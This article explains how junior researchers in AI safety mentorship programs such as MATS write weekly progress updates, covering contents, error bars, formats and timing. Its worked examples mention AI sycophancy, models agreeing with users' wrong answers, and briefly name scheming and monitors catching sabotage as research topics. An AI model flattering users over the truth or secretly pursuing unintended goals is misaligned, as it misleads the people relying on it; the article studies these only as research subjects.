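# Weekly written progress updates to research mentors in AI safety programs

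## Why mentors ask for written updates

A written progress update is a short account of recent results, problems and plans that a junior researcher sends to a supervisor, usually around the time of their weekly meeting. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, many newcomers learn research in short programs, supervised by mentors who also have full-time jobs elsewhere. These mentors usually have an hour or two a week for each project. Several ask for written updates, mostly because of how they want to use that time.

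### MATS and its check-ins

Much of the published advice comes from people at one program, MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced ones for about three months in Berkeley or London. MATS once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. The program has begun to call its participants fellows, though many mentors still say scholars. It has grown fast, from 63 scholars in winter 2023-24 (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*) to a planned 120 fellows, with 100 mentors, in summer 2026, its largest program up to then (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

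MATS tells fellows in its *Frequently asked questions* to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent contact over Slack. Meeting time varies a good deal between mentors. In the *Autumn 2026* cohort, two biosecurity groups offered a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that does mathematical work on neural networks, two to three hours a week was "not uncommon". Scholars in the winter of 2023–24 estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. The average was 3.0, so some scholars must have had much more time than the median.

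Weekly check-ins can take up much of a mentor's time and still give scholars little time to discuss their work. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside trained AI models. He has supervised about 60 scholars, according to MATS's profile, *Neel Nanda*. In August 2025, when recruiting scholars for the following January, he offered each pair a 1.5-hour weekly check-in and "some Slack support". He planned to take about eight scholars, so he would spend about six hours a week in check-ins, most of a working day, for twelve weeks, in addition to the time he spent answering messages. If each scholar works 40 hours a week, a pair has 90 minutes to get advice on 80 hours of work.

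Rocket and colleagues describe mentor time as the program's bottleneck. When they asked mentors what they would give up to take on one more scholar, 95 percent said time on their own projects. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, partly because they are too busy to make time for their students.

MATS has tried to stretch mentors' time by employing research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, follow the projects and help remove whatever stops or slows the work. In *About my Job*, a London research manager lists a weekly conversation of about 30 minutes with each scholar. They spend part of it preparing for the mentor by working out what the scholar is unsure about and what input the scholar needs.

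Research management at MATS grew out of an experiment with written reports. Until autumn 2023, MATS offered scholars optional coaching sessions, and the coaches did not usually talk to the mentors. Then Ethan Perez, a mentor who works at the AI company Anthropic, arranged for a MATS coordinator to hold a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his scholars. The coordinator asked about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, how much computing power the scholar needed and any feedback for Perez. Perez received the answers as a weekly report. He said that these notes added "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support.

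That testimonial comes from the mentor who helped set up the pilot, and it concerns notes on obstacles and morale at least as much as experimental results. In the survey of the next cohort, the median mentor reported a more modest benefit of four productive hours gained from research management as a whole. Still, Perez found that he could read things he had been using live conversations to learn.

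### What the hour is for

Nanda's explanation of why so little supervision helps starts with how quickly people can learn different research skills. Somebody who writes and debugs an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether it worked. Learning when to abandon a direction takes weeks, because it takes that long to see whether the decision was right, and learning to come up with good research ideas takes months. Nanda calls these slower skills research taste, the judgment needed to choose problems, design experiments and know when to change course. Taste is slow to acquire but quick to use, so an experienced researcher may suspect after a few minutes with the results that a question leads nowhere, while a scholar may need a month to discover this.

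Nanda therefore sees his main job as guiding scholars with his own research taste while they develop theirs. He helps them decide which of several promising directions to pursue and which experiment to run first. He looks for explanations of a result that the scholar has missed, and for flaws the scholar is too close to the work to notice. He points to earlier papers so that scholars don't repeat them by accident. He also thinks a mentor can be extremely valuable by pressing a scholar to drop a failing direction. He adds that some scholars benefit simply from having to present their work to someone.

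A mentor needs to know where the project stands before doing any of this, and a live meeting is a slow way to find out, since most people read faster than others talk. If each scholar in one of Nanda's pairs spends 15 minutes recounting the week, a third of the 90 minutes is gone before the mentor has done anything that a research manager or a friend couldn't do. In a half-hour meeting, a single 15-minute account takes up half the time.

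In the last weeks of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, one scholar spoke with their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and spent most of that time "giving update on my work". The scholar rated the mentorship as only a small part of the value of MATS. They also complained of getting almost no help over Slack, so the time spent on updates was probably not the only problem. Written updates could have freed most of each meeting for questions, but they could not have made the mentor more available.

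Going over the week together can be worthwhile when a written record already exists. A mentor in the summer 2026 program, whose group studies AI control (methods for limiting the damage that an untrustworthy AI system could do), uses the weekly hour for high-level guidance and for going through the scholar's research log, where the two of them can stop at anything that looks odd. The same mentor also finds daily updates on Slack very useful.

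### The case for writing it down

Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) explains most fully why mentors ask for written updates. It includes his working norms for projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote those norms with junior collaborators in mind and invites more experienced ones to work more independently. His reasons come from his experience as a supervisor, and he offers no measurements.

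Perez begins by admitting that he is involved in many projects and, by the time he hears about an experiment again, has often forgotten the specifics of what he and the scholar last discussed. Scholars can easily overlook this because they have thought about little else all week. Chua and Hughes, both former MATS scholars, give the same warning in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*. They advise opening a weekly presentation with the main points of the last meeting, because a mentor with several projects and people to manage needs reminding. Hughes worked under Perez, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that scholars who were mentored found the point worth passing on.

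A mentor who has forgotten something can ask the scholar, but asking over Slack is slow. Perez warns that one or two missing details about how a scholar ran an experiment often make its results impossible to interpret, and that after the scholar clarifies, he may not look again for 12 hours or more. For example, a scholar might report that a monitoring program caught 80 percent of the sabotage attempts in a test, but leave out how often it raised the alarm over harmless behavior. A monitor that flags everything would catch 100 percent, so the mentor can't tell whether 80 is good. If he asks and the scholar answers within five minutes, he may already be in meetings and not reply until the next day.

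Perez advises scholars to keep the experiments they run often to about 16 hours at most, so that they can start one in the evening and read the result in the morning. At that pace, a scholar who waits half a day for a reply loses about one round of experiments, unless they have something else to run in the meantime. The wait can be much longer, since Perez says that he sometimes takes between one and seven days to respond on Slack. Adding a few sentences of context to the original message takes far less time.

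Written updates also help divide the work between scholar and mentor. Perez asks scholars to bring a prioritized list of possible next steps, even when they are unsure of it, because it is easier for others to rank a list than to invent one. The scholar has spent the week with the data and knows what is practical to try, while the mentor knows less about the project but more about which kinds of experiment tend to produce useful results, which fits Nanda's account of taste. With a list, the mentor can apply that judgment at once, but to answer "what should I do next?" they must first reconstruct the whole situation. The scholar also learns from seeing each week where the mentor's ordering differs from their own, and can ask why. Ideally, Perez wants scholars to make better proposals than he would, so that he has little to do except approve them.

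Ranking possible next steps doesn't help if the right one is missing from the list, and a scholar who has spent three weeks on an idea is unlikely to list "give up" as an option. This is one reason Perez wants plots, tables and other concrete results alongside the proposals. A supervisor who sees the results may notice something the scholar missed, which wouldn't happen if the scholar only described them in general terms.

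Perez also wants to hear from scholars between meetings, and he suggests that junior collaborators post on Slack after roughly every full day of work. He doesn't promise to reply, but skimming the posts gives him a chance to notice when someone is stuck or doing unnecessary work. Without them, a scholar who chose a wrong approach the day after a weekly meeting could pursue it for most of a week before he found out, and a week is a tenth of a ten-week program. Frequent updates matter less as researchers gain experience. For senior collaborators, Perez is content with weekly meetings and occasional messages.

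People other than the mentor may also read an update. Perez says that others on a project may have missed the conversation in which he and the scholar planned an experiment, so they need the background too. This matters in groups such as the Anthropic one at MATS, where a project can have co-mentors who come to meetings only as needed. Programs also have an interest in a written record. SPAR, another program that matches mentees with mentors for three-month projects, requires regular written reports from mentees to make sure they keep making progress. Such a report is partly a check on the scholar, and may call for a different degree of frankness than one meant to help a mentor think.

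The last reason is that writing an update can help the researcher even if nobody reads it. Nanda observes that researchers often understand what a project has been about only when they write it up, and that this is also when they notice its limitations and the experiments they forgot to run. He is talking about papers and public posts, which take far more work than a weekly message, so an update presumably helps less. But researchers write updates every week, while there is still time to run the forgotten experiments. A scholar surveyed by Rocket and colleagues reported a similar benefit from recapping the team's achievements that week and its next steps with a research manager.

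Nanda also suggests that scholars prepare for a meeting by listing their questions and writing down how they expect the mentor to answer. They then ask the questions, compare the mentor's answers with their predictions, and find out why any differ. These notes are for the scholar's own use, and help the scholar learn the mentor's taste by trying to predict it. The exercise can also expose gaps in understanding, since a scholar who cannot guess what the mentor will say about a result may not yet have worked out what it means.

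## What an update should contain

Chua and Hughes wrote about slides and Perez wrote about meeting agendas, but they recommend much the same contents. An update that follows their advice starts with what the scholar and mentor agreed last time, followed by what happened, the evidence, the scholar's questions, and a ranked list of next steps.

Chua and Hughes take their examples from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users rather than tell them the truth. Suppose a scholar trains a model to disagree politely, and its rate of sycophantic answers falls from 51.4 percent to 41.6 percent. Those two percentages come from one of Chua and Hughes's charts, and the rest of the example is fictional.

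### The plan and the result

An update should open with a sentence or two on what the scholar and mentor decided at the last meeting, and why. The mentor can then check that the scholar ran the experiment they had agreed on. Without this reminder, the mentor may give advice about an experiment the scholar didn't run.

The main result comes next, along with whether the experiment worked. Chua and Hughes point out that the mentor's job depends on which happened. If it worked, the mentor will think about sanity checks, control experiments and other settings to try. If it failed, the mentor will help work out why, and may suggest better training data or a different prompt. A scholar who lists results without saying whether the experiment worked leaves the mentor unsure which job to do, and one who calls a doubtful result a success gets advice on how to extend it. Often the scholar can't tell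 yet, and the mentor has to judge whether the question is worth collecting more data on.

An update with several results should start with the most important one. Perez warns in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that people spend too long on whatever comes up early in a meeting, because there still seems to be plenty of time. He suggests deciding beforehand how long each point should take. Chua and Hughes put these times on an agenda slide, so that the mentor knows whether there is time to go into detail. A commenter on their post also suggests that scholars say what they want from the meeting, since a mentor listens differently when the scholar wants advice on a decision than when they only want to share news.

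### Evidence the mentor can check

Because their conclusions might be wrong, Chua and Hughes also show the experiment's "raw ingredients" so that people in the meeting can criticize it. The most important ingredient is the exact prompt, which they place beside the chart. A mentor who sees only a sycophancy rate can't tell whether the prompt said "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm not sure" or "I'm a geography teacher and I know it's Sydney", which puts much more pressure on the model. A long prompt can be shortened, with the full text at the end.

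The chart should be easy to read. Its axis label should name the measure and say which direction is good, because a lower bar is better for sycophancy but worse for accuracy. Printing the values on the bars saves the reader from estimating them. Chua and Hughes allow three to five colors at most, typically for the model before the change, the model after it and a control. They avoid heatmaps because readers have to search along two axes to find one value. The commenter thinks more bars are fine and recommends drawing them horizontally to keep the labels readable.

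The same commenter recommends showing real model outputs, because it is harder to fool yourself when you look at them. For instance, the trained model might have learned to dodge the question, and a grading program might count every dodge as an honest answer. The measured rate of dishonest answers would fall, and only someone who read the answers would know why. A few random outputs are better for this than the scholar's favorites.

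Chua and Hughes also advise against showing every setup. A scholar who tried ten should lead with the best one, or the one the mentor would find most interesting. This saves time, but the best result may be due to chance. If ten interventions all do nothing, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to have an effect at the usual 95 percent standard. A scholar who shows only the best setup should therefore say how many they tried.

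The other setups can go in an appendix, along with answers to questions the mentor is likely to ask. If training hasn't helped, the mentor may ask whether more data would, so Chua and Hughes suggest having a comparison ready, such as 1,000 training examples against 20,000. They also use the appendix for training settings, an example of what they are measuring, and simple baselines that could invalidate the result. A scholar who keeps good notes can put the appendix together quickly. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes describes teams that make a page for each experiment, add figures and thoughts as they go, and return to it when they prepare slides. The pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them.

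### How sure the scholar can be

A mentor will want to know whether the scholar simply got lucky with a handful of samples, so Chua and Hughes put error bars on their charts. For a rate, they use the standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary if the scholar repeated the experiment with fresh samples:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the rate and N is the number of samples. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate. If the scholar repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate.

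Suppose the scholar has 200 independent answers from each model. Before training, the standard error is √(0.514 × 0.486 / 200), or 0.035, so the margin is 6.9 points and the interval runs from 44.5 to 58.3 percent. After training, the margin is 6.8 points and the interval runs from 34.8 to 48.4 percent.

The update should put the error bar on the difference between the two rates, as the commenter on Chua and Hughes's post advises. The two rates are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions at once, so the margin for the difference is √(6.9² + 6.8²), or 9.7 points, rather than the sum of nearly 14. The drop of 9.8 points therefore has an interval of about 0.1 to 19.5 points, which barely excludes zero even though the intervals for the two rates overlap. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists concluding from such an overlap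 that the difference could easily be chance among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. A large majority of scientists made this mistake in informal polls described in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*.

A single different answer could change the conclusion. Two hundred yes-or-no answers can't produce exactly 51.4 or 41.6 percent. The nearest possible counts are 103 and 83 sycophantic answers, which give an interval of 0.3 to 19.7 points. If the untrained model had given 102 sycophantic answers instead of 103, the interval would have started at −0.2 and included zero.

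The number of samples also determines what the scholar should ask. The table assumes the two rates stay the same and only the sample size changes.

| Samples per model | 95% interval for the drop | What the scholar can say | Question for the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −9.7 to 29.3 points | "I can't tell yet" | Is this promising enough to pay for more samples? |
| 200 | 0.1 to 19.5 points | "It probably helped, but I don't know how much" | Should I confirm this before building on it? |
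| 1,000 | 5.4 to 14.2 points | "The rate fell" | Which other explanation should I rule out first? |

If samples are easy to collect, a scholar with 50 of them can run more overnight without asking the mentor, and bring a better question to the meeting. Paul Bogdan, a psychologist who worked with Nanda as a MATS scholar, gives similar advice in *Statistical Suggestions for Mech Interp Research and Beyond*. He says researchers should just collect more data when a p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, falls between 0.01 and 0.05. The result with 200 samples is in that range, with a p-value of about 0.048. Bogdan reports that when researchers repeated psychology studies, main effects with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 held up only 28 percent of the time, against 74 percent for smaller p-values. Psychologists have had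 stronger incentives to massage their results, so the figures may not carry over to AI experiments, but a scholar should still be wary of a p-value this close to 0.05.

A scholar can also use the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) to calculate in advance how many samples to collect. If the true drop is 9.8 points, the scholar needs about 400 samples per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 200, the chance is about 50 percent. Perez recommends at least 300 test examples for a clean signal and considers 1,000 pretty safe.

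These calculations assume that the samples are independent. A model that flatters the user once on a question will probably do it again, so ten answers to each of 20 questions give the mentor less information than one answer to each of 200 questions. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. An update should therefore include the number of different questions the scholar used. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their scores question by question also helps, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the drop narrows to between 2.9 and 16.7 points, as if the scholar had doubled the number of samples.

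The simple formula is also less reliable when samples are few. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 samples, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. It is least reliable when the rate is near zero or 100 percent. If a model gives no sycophantic answers in 20 tries, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs up to 16 percent. Their alternatives take a few lines of code, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes intervals and significance tests from a table of individual results. Chua and Hughes call the formula a heuristic because it ignores variation from random seeds and prompt wording, but it is still good enough to keep a scholar from presenting a result from 50 samples as a discovery.

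### Questions and next steps

Perez asks for a list of where input from others would help. He sometimes brings questions to a meeting, but by default he leaves the agenda to the people running the experiments, so a doubt the scholar doesn't mention may never be discussed. A general question like "Any thoughts?" doesn't help much, because the mentor can't tell which decision the scholar is stuck on.

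Once the questions are written down, the scholar can try Nanda's exercise and predict the mentor's answers before the meeting. In *My Research Process*, he advises predicting the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose the scholar expects the mentor to ask for more samples, but the mentor asks whether the trained model now disagrees with users who are right. The scholar was wondering whether the drop was real, while the mentor was questioning the scholar's interpretation of it. To understand a surprise like this, Nanda restates the other person's argument in his own words and asks what he has missed. He calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

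The interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposes a similar exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The scholar lists research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones they disagree about. Getting the mentor's opinion is faster than testing every idea, but mentors can be wrong. Olah quotes another researcher, Christian Szegedy, as saying that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to discourage them are less likely to tell the story. A scholar who gets good at Nanda's exercise has learned how one mentor thinks, but still has to check whether the mentor is right.

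The update ends with proposed next steps in order of priority, for the mentor to approve or rearrange. It helps to give a reason for each step and a rough estimate of the effort involved. Before starting an experiment, Hughes's team asks why they should run it, what result they expect, whether learning that would be useful, and whether they are changing too many things at once. If the scholar can't answer these questions about a step, it probably belongs lower on the list.

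An update should also include blockers. Perez asks for short daily messages with the headings "Last", "Next" and "Blockers", where "Blockers" covers doubts and fears as well as technical problems. Chua and Hughes include requests for resources such as computing power. A mentor may be able to approve more in a minute, but only if they know that the scholar has run out.

### A good update and a poor one

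The following update is invented, and uses the result with 200 samples per model.

An update should cover what was agreed last time, the result, the evidence, questions for the mentor, the next steps and anything blocking them. For example, suppose a mentee had agreed to test whether training on 2,000 examples of polite disagreement makes a model less sycophantic. The mentee might report that it probably does, but that the evidence is weak. The model agreed with a user's wrong answer in 51.4% of cases before training and 41.6% after, a drop of 9.8 points (95% interval: 0.1 to 19.5). The mentee would add that each model answered a different set of 200 questions, once each, and that no other training data was tried. They would include an example prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure," to which the trained model still replied, "Yes, it's Sydney."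 The chart, all prompts and 20 random answers per model would go in an appendix. The mentee would then ask whether to confirm the drop before trying a second model, adding that they think so. Because the model may now disagree with everyone, they would also ask whether testing it on users who are right is a good enough check. Their next steps, in order, would be to run both models on the same 600 new questions (two hours), test both on users who are right (half a day), and repeat with a second model if the drop survives. Finally, they would say that their API credit will run out after the second step and ask the mentor to approve another $200.

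The mentor could answer most of this in a few lines. With 50 samples per model, the scholar would have to give the result as "I can't tell yet", and the first question would be pointless because they would obviously need more samples before trying a second model.

The same scholar might have sent this instead, also invented:

> Hi! Really good week. The disagreement training worked and sycophancy is down by almost 20%!! I tried a few other settings too, and there's a heatmap with everything attached. The API was giving me some trouble but I mostly got around it. I might try a bigger model next, or change the prompt, or go back to that reward model idea. What do you think I should do?

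"Almost 20%" is correct as a relative drop, since 9.8 is 19 percent of 51.4, but many readers would take it to mean a drop of 20 percentage points. The message gives neither the two rates nor the number of samples, so the mentor can't see how weak the evidence is. A mentor who reads that the training worked may well agree to the bigger model, and the scholar could then spend a week building on an effect that doesn't exist.

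"A few other settings" could mean two or twenty, and the more settings the scholar tried, the more likely it is that the best result was luck. The API trouble may also matter, because if some requests failed and the scholar left them out, the two models may have answered different kinds of questions. The heatmap may contain the answers, but the mentor would have to search for them.

The closing question is the hardest to answer because the scholar lists three ideas without ranking them, giving reasons for them or saying how much work each would take. The scholar also assumes that the mentor remembers "that reward model idea". The mentor would have to write back to ask for the prompt, the sample size and the number of settings before giving useful advice.

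## When to send an update, in what form, and who writes it

A scholar can report a result in a Slack message, a shared document or slides. The best choice depends mostly on when the mentor will look at it. For example, if the weekly meeting is on Friday, a mentor can catch a mistake in a Slack message on Wednesday but won't see the slides until the meeting.

### Slack, documents and slides

Slack is best for quick corrections and short questions. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez asks scholars to post everything about a project in one channel so that everyone involved can see what the others are doing. He encourages the other members to read the updates and comment, and if the mentor is busy, they may well spot a mistake first. Scholars tag him when they want his opinion and message him directly if something is private or urgent.

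Alexander Hägele was a PhD student in machine learning at the Swiss university EPFL when he joined the first Anthropic Fellowship in AI safety in 2025. He based his guide for students, *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me*, on a similar list by another researcher, Javier Rando, keeping some tips, adapting others and adding his own. He wants students to settle simple and organizational questions on Slack to leave the meeting free for research.

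Slack makes a poor record because a plot from three weeks ago is buried under newer messages. Perez often starts a document when he begins running experiments, and adds plots, statistics and thoughts as the results come in. He uses it to remind himself what he did and to discuss results in weekly meetings, and he points other people to it. He may clean up a very detailed log before showing it to others, but he wouldn't spend much time on this.

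Hägele asks for a shorter document, which he and the student set up at the start of the project. It covers the project's goal, what they want to show and why, and how they plan to do it, and it also holds notes from their meetings. He finds that people easily lose perspective once they are deep in experiments. A mentor can look up an experiment in the log and check in the overview whether it still serves the project's purpose.

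Documents are also good for detailed feedback, since a comment stays next to the sentence or plot it is about. In MATS's autumn 2026 program, the mentors of a group working on physical defenses against engineered pathogens answer quick questions on Slack but suggest Google Docs comments for anything more substantial.

Perez prefers slides for the meeting itself. He finds them easier to follow than a text-heavy document or a scholar talking without visuals, and nobody has to wait while someone looks for a plot. He thinks this varies a little between supervisors, and calls a document of results the next best option. Hägele lets his students choose, and some use slides, some use a Google Doc, and some bring nothing. If they want to show results, he suggests picking out the interesting ones beforehand so that the two of them don't have to search through the student's code.

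### Before the meeting or in it

Perez wants to see the slides in the meeting and doesn't ask for them in advance. Chua and Hughes also describe scholars presenting slides live. The scholar then knows the mentor has looked at the results, and can often tell when a plot confuses them. For video calls, Perez recommends a picture-in-picture window so that presenters can watch people's faces while sharing their screen. But a mentor who first sees the results in the meeting has to react to them on the spot.

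If the scholar sends the update a day earlier, the mentor has time to think about it and can ask for a missing number while the scholar can still find it. This only works if the mentor reads it. Several MATS mentors offer to look at work between meetings. One group that studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, expects to discuss experiment designs and results in writing. A Google DeepMind mentor who is "generally quite hands-off" invites fellows to send documents and paper drafts, according to MATS's description of its empirical track. A mentor in the MATS track for founders and field-builders meets for an hour a week and also exchanges drafts and messages. None of them promises to read a report before every meeting, so a scholar should ask whether their mentor will. A scholar who is presenting slides anyway can send them the evening before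 with almost no extra work.

Perez says an agenda can take as little as five or ten minutes to prepare, and up to an hour if there is a lot to explain or plot. Spending much longer is probably a mistake. In his list of what makes a strong collaborator, he weights clear communication at 5 percent and the speed of implementing ideas at 45 percent.

Some preparation is still worth the scholar's time. Rocket and colleagues found that, among people who gained working time from research management, mentors valued their time at an average of $690 an hour and scholars valued theirs at $160. At those rates, half an hour of a scholar's preparation is worthwhile if it saves the mentor seven minutes. These figures are very rough because they come from people's guesses about what the support was worth to them. They also leave out what the scholar gains from better advice.

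### How often to write

Perez asks junior collaborators to write daily Slack posts, but he is happy to reduce them later in a project if they become too much, and he says it isn't a big problem if someone doesn't want to write them. As an example of someone experienced enough to work more independently, he gives a person with at least two first-author or co-first-author machine learning papers.

Because his replies can take up to a week, he invites scholars to book a call whenever he isn't responsive enough. In his experience people almost always book too few calls. He also wants a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in front of a group.

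Hägele's advice sounds like the opposite. He tells students that he won't micromanage them and that they don't have to share every small update on Slack immediately. In meetings, he doesn't want them to list completed tasks or justify a slow week, because they don't need to prove their productivity to him. They can cancel a meeting if there is nothing to discuss or Slack would do, and he will take this as a sign of foresight.

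Some of the difference comes from the students. Hägele's students may have coursework or job applications, and some do a project only for credits, while MATS expects 40 hours a week. Perez asks for a post after each full day of work, so a student who spends one day a week on a project would post only once a week under his rule too. Hägele also wants to hear about serious problems quickly. He tells students to ask questions on Slack as they come up, and to ask for help if they have been stuck for, say, a full day. Hägele objects to lists of tasks in meetings, while Perez wants them on Slack, so a scholar could easily follow both.

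Hägele and Perez still disagree about who should notice that something is wrong. Hägele relies on students to ask, while Perez skims the posts for work that seems unnecessary. Perez's rule seems safer for a newcomer with only ten weeks, because scholars doing unnecessary work usually don't know it and so don't think to ask. Scholars may start choosing tasks that will sound good in the evening post, but a mentor can reduce this risk by making clear, as Hägele does, that a bad day needs no excuse.

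Canceling a meeting for lack of results makes sense when the scholar has been ill or has spent the week coding without problems. But a scholar who has no results because the experiment keeps failing has plenty to discuss. Hägele asks students to tell him when they are frustrated and what they think is going wrong, so he presumably wouldn't want them to cancel then.

### What other mentors ask for

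MATS mentors usually say how long they meet and how fast they reply, but few say what an update should look like. The control mentor in the summer 2026 program who finds daily posts useful is an exception. The table compares some of their habits with those of Perez and Hägele.

| Mentor or group | Regular meeting | Between meetings | Usual reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | Weekly | Daily Slack posts from junior collaborators | Sometimes 1–7 days |
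| Hägele | 30–45 minutes a week | Questions on Slack as they come up | As soon as he can |
| AI control, summer 2026 | 1 hour a week | Daily Slack updates | Within 2 days |
| Scheming, autumn 2026 | 1 hour a week | Discussion of experiment designs and results | Within a day |
| AI and biosecurity, autumn 2026 | 30 minutes on Mondays and Thursdays | The same, but no help with debugging | Within a day |
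| Physical defenses, autumn 2026 | 30–60 minutes a week | Slack for quick questions, Google Docs comments for feedback | Same working day for quick questions |

The mentor who meets on Mondays and Thursdays spends an hour a week in total, like several of the others, but catches mistakes sooner. A scholar who takes a wrong turn at a random point in a five-day week waits an average of 2.5 working days for a weekly meeting, but only 1.3 with meetings on Monday and Thursday. Another mentor, who works on security and benchmarks, strongly prefers several short meetings to one long one, except at the start of a project. But scholar and mentor then have to catch up twice, so it matters even more that the mentor reads something beforehand.

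Fellows can also report to each other. In one Google DeepMind group, teams of two or three discuss their experiments every day and use the weekly meeting to decide on direction and priorities. Some project teams in the Anthropic group meet daily without their mentors. These discussions may catch many of the mistakes that a daily post would, but the mentor won't know what the team discussed unless someone writes it down.

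### Who writes the update

At MATS, a research manager may write the report that the mentor reads. A commenter on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues suggested that managers gradually stop writing these reports during the program and help scholars write their own. Scholars would then learn to "manage up", or communicate well with their supervisors, which the commenter suspected was one of the most important soft skills in research.

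A MATS research manager agreed that the skill matters, but said scholars are extremely short of time during the ten-week main phase. If somebody else writes the reports, scholars can spend more time on research and on learning the technical skills MATS is best placed to teach, and in theory they could learn to manage up elsewhere. The manager was open to a workshop near the end of the ten weeks, or to teaching the skill during the extension, when scholars work more independently. MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of fellows who apply for an extension, but those who leave after the main phase would miss any later training.

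A scholar who spends half an hour a week on an update uses only five hours of a 400-hour program, or a little over 1 percent. Having a manager write it wouldn't save all of that time, because the manager would first have to get the facts from the scholar. Scholars do seem to benefit from talking to their managers, and the median scholar estimated that these meetings gained them ten productive hours over the program. That is a good reason to keep the meetings, but scholars could have them and still write their own updates.

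Updates written by research managers may also be less accurate, since a manager who doesn't fully understand an experiment could leave out a detail the mentor needs to interpret it. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors which skills research managers could develop, 40 percent of those who had a manager suggested more research experience. But a manager may notice problems that the scholar is too embarrassed to mention.

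In the same discussion, Henry Sleight, who used to write reports for Perez, described a compromise: he had scholars edit his drafts before he sent them. This probably takes scholars less time than writing from scratch, and they can correct technical mistakes. They can also learn from how someone else describes their week. The manager may be less frank about a scholar's difficulties in a draft the scholar will edit, but can still raise them with the mentor separately.

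Scholars could also take over the writing in stages, as some PhD students do with papers. In *Advising Logistics Circa 2024*, Raffel (2024) says he might write most of an inexperienced student's first paper, share the writing of the second and third, and then ask the student for full first drafts. This takes years with papers but could take ten weeks with weekly updates. The manager might write the first two updates, have the scholar edit the next three, and leave the rest to the scholar.

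The questions and proposed next steps should come from the scholar from the first week, even if someone else writes the rest of the update. Perez sees proposing experiments as practice in choosing them, and scholars lose that practice if the manager proposes the experiments.

### Agreeing on a routine in the first week

Perez says all his norms are open to discussion, and Hägele asks students to tell him early if something could work better. A scholar can therefore suggest a routine as soon as they know who their mentor is. Fellows in the Anthropic group usually learn who their mentor is in the second week, after spending about a week trying out projects.

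1. Ask whether the mentor reads updates before meetings or would rather see the results there. If they aren't sure, send the slides the evening before and present them anyway.
2. Choose a day and time for the update. If the mentor usually takes a day to reply, send it two days before the meeting, which leaves a day to answer any questions.
3. Ask how many minutes the mentor can spend reading, and keep the update to that length. Everything else can go in the log.
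4. Agree on how soon the mentor will reply, and what to do if they don't. Hägele admits that he forgets things he has promised and welcomes frequent reminders. Perez would rather the scholar book a call.
5. If there is a research manager, decide who writes which part and who sends it.
6. Try the routine for two weeks, then ask the mentor what they didn't read.

The scholar can put most of this in one message, such as this invented one:

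> For the next two weeks, I'd like to post three lines on Slack after each working day. I'd also like to send you my main plot, questions and next steps by noon on Mondays, before our Wednesday meeting. The Monday update should take about five minutes to read. You said you usually reply within a day, so if I haven't heard from you by Tuesday afternoon, I'll send a reminder and start on the first of the next steps. Would that work, or would you rather see everything in the meeting?

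## What users report and how updates go wrong

Only a few scholars have described their weekly updates in public. The most detailed account is by a member of MATS's Team Shard, who worked under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic from January to March 2026. Every Thursday morning, the scholar and a teammate presented Google Slides. They had just under an hour to show the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week.

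The whole week built up to Thursday, and some teammates said Friday felt like limbo. The scholar found the precise feedback extremely valuable, but also found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day had gone into an experiment that was doomed from the start.

If the scholar had posted the plan on Slack before starting, as Perez asks, a mentor might have objected in time. That would have taken some luck, because the mentors were usually busy and answered Slack when they had free time. The scholar therefore recommends replying at once when a mentor writes, while the mentor is still available. Other fellows can also catch mistakes. Through chats over dinner, this scholar avoided pursuing two good ideas that other people were already working on.

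A scholar surveyed by Rocket and colleagues praised daily written updates and called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. The scholar's mentor read the updates every day, answered questions, and sent new ideas several times a week. A mentor this attentive would probably have helped a great deal anyway, but the updates gave them something to respond to.

In a comment on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a fellow who had worked with Perez for some months writes that most of Perez's collaborators underrate the value of overcommunicating with him and book too few meetings. Perez agrees, though a mentor who dislikes Slack might not.

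### How much time to spend

Chua initially spent one to two days a week on his slides, and later half a day. Over a ten-week program, half a day a week adds up to five working days, and two days a week to twenty. He still thinks the time was well spent, partly because experiments only matter if people understand them. Making slides also improved his experiments, because he would notice that his error bars were large and he needed more samples, or that he was missing a control.

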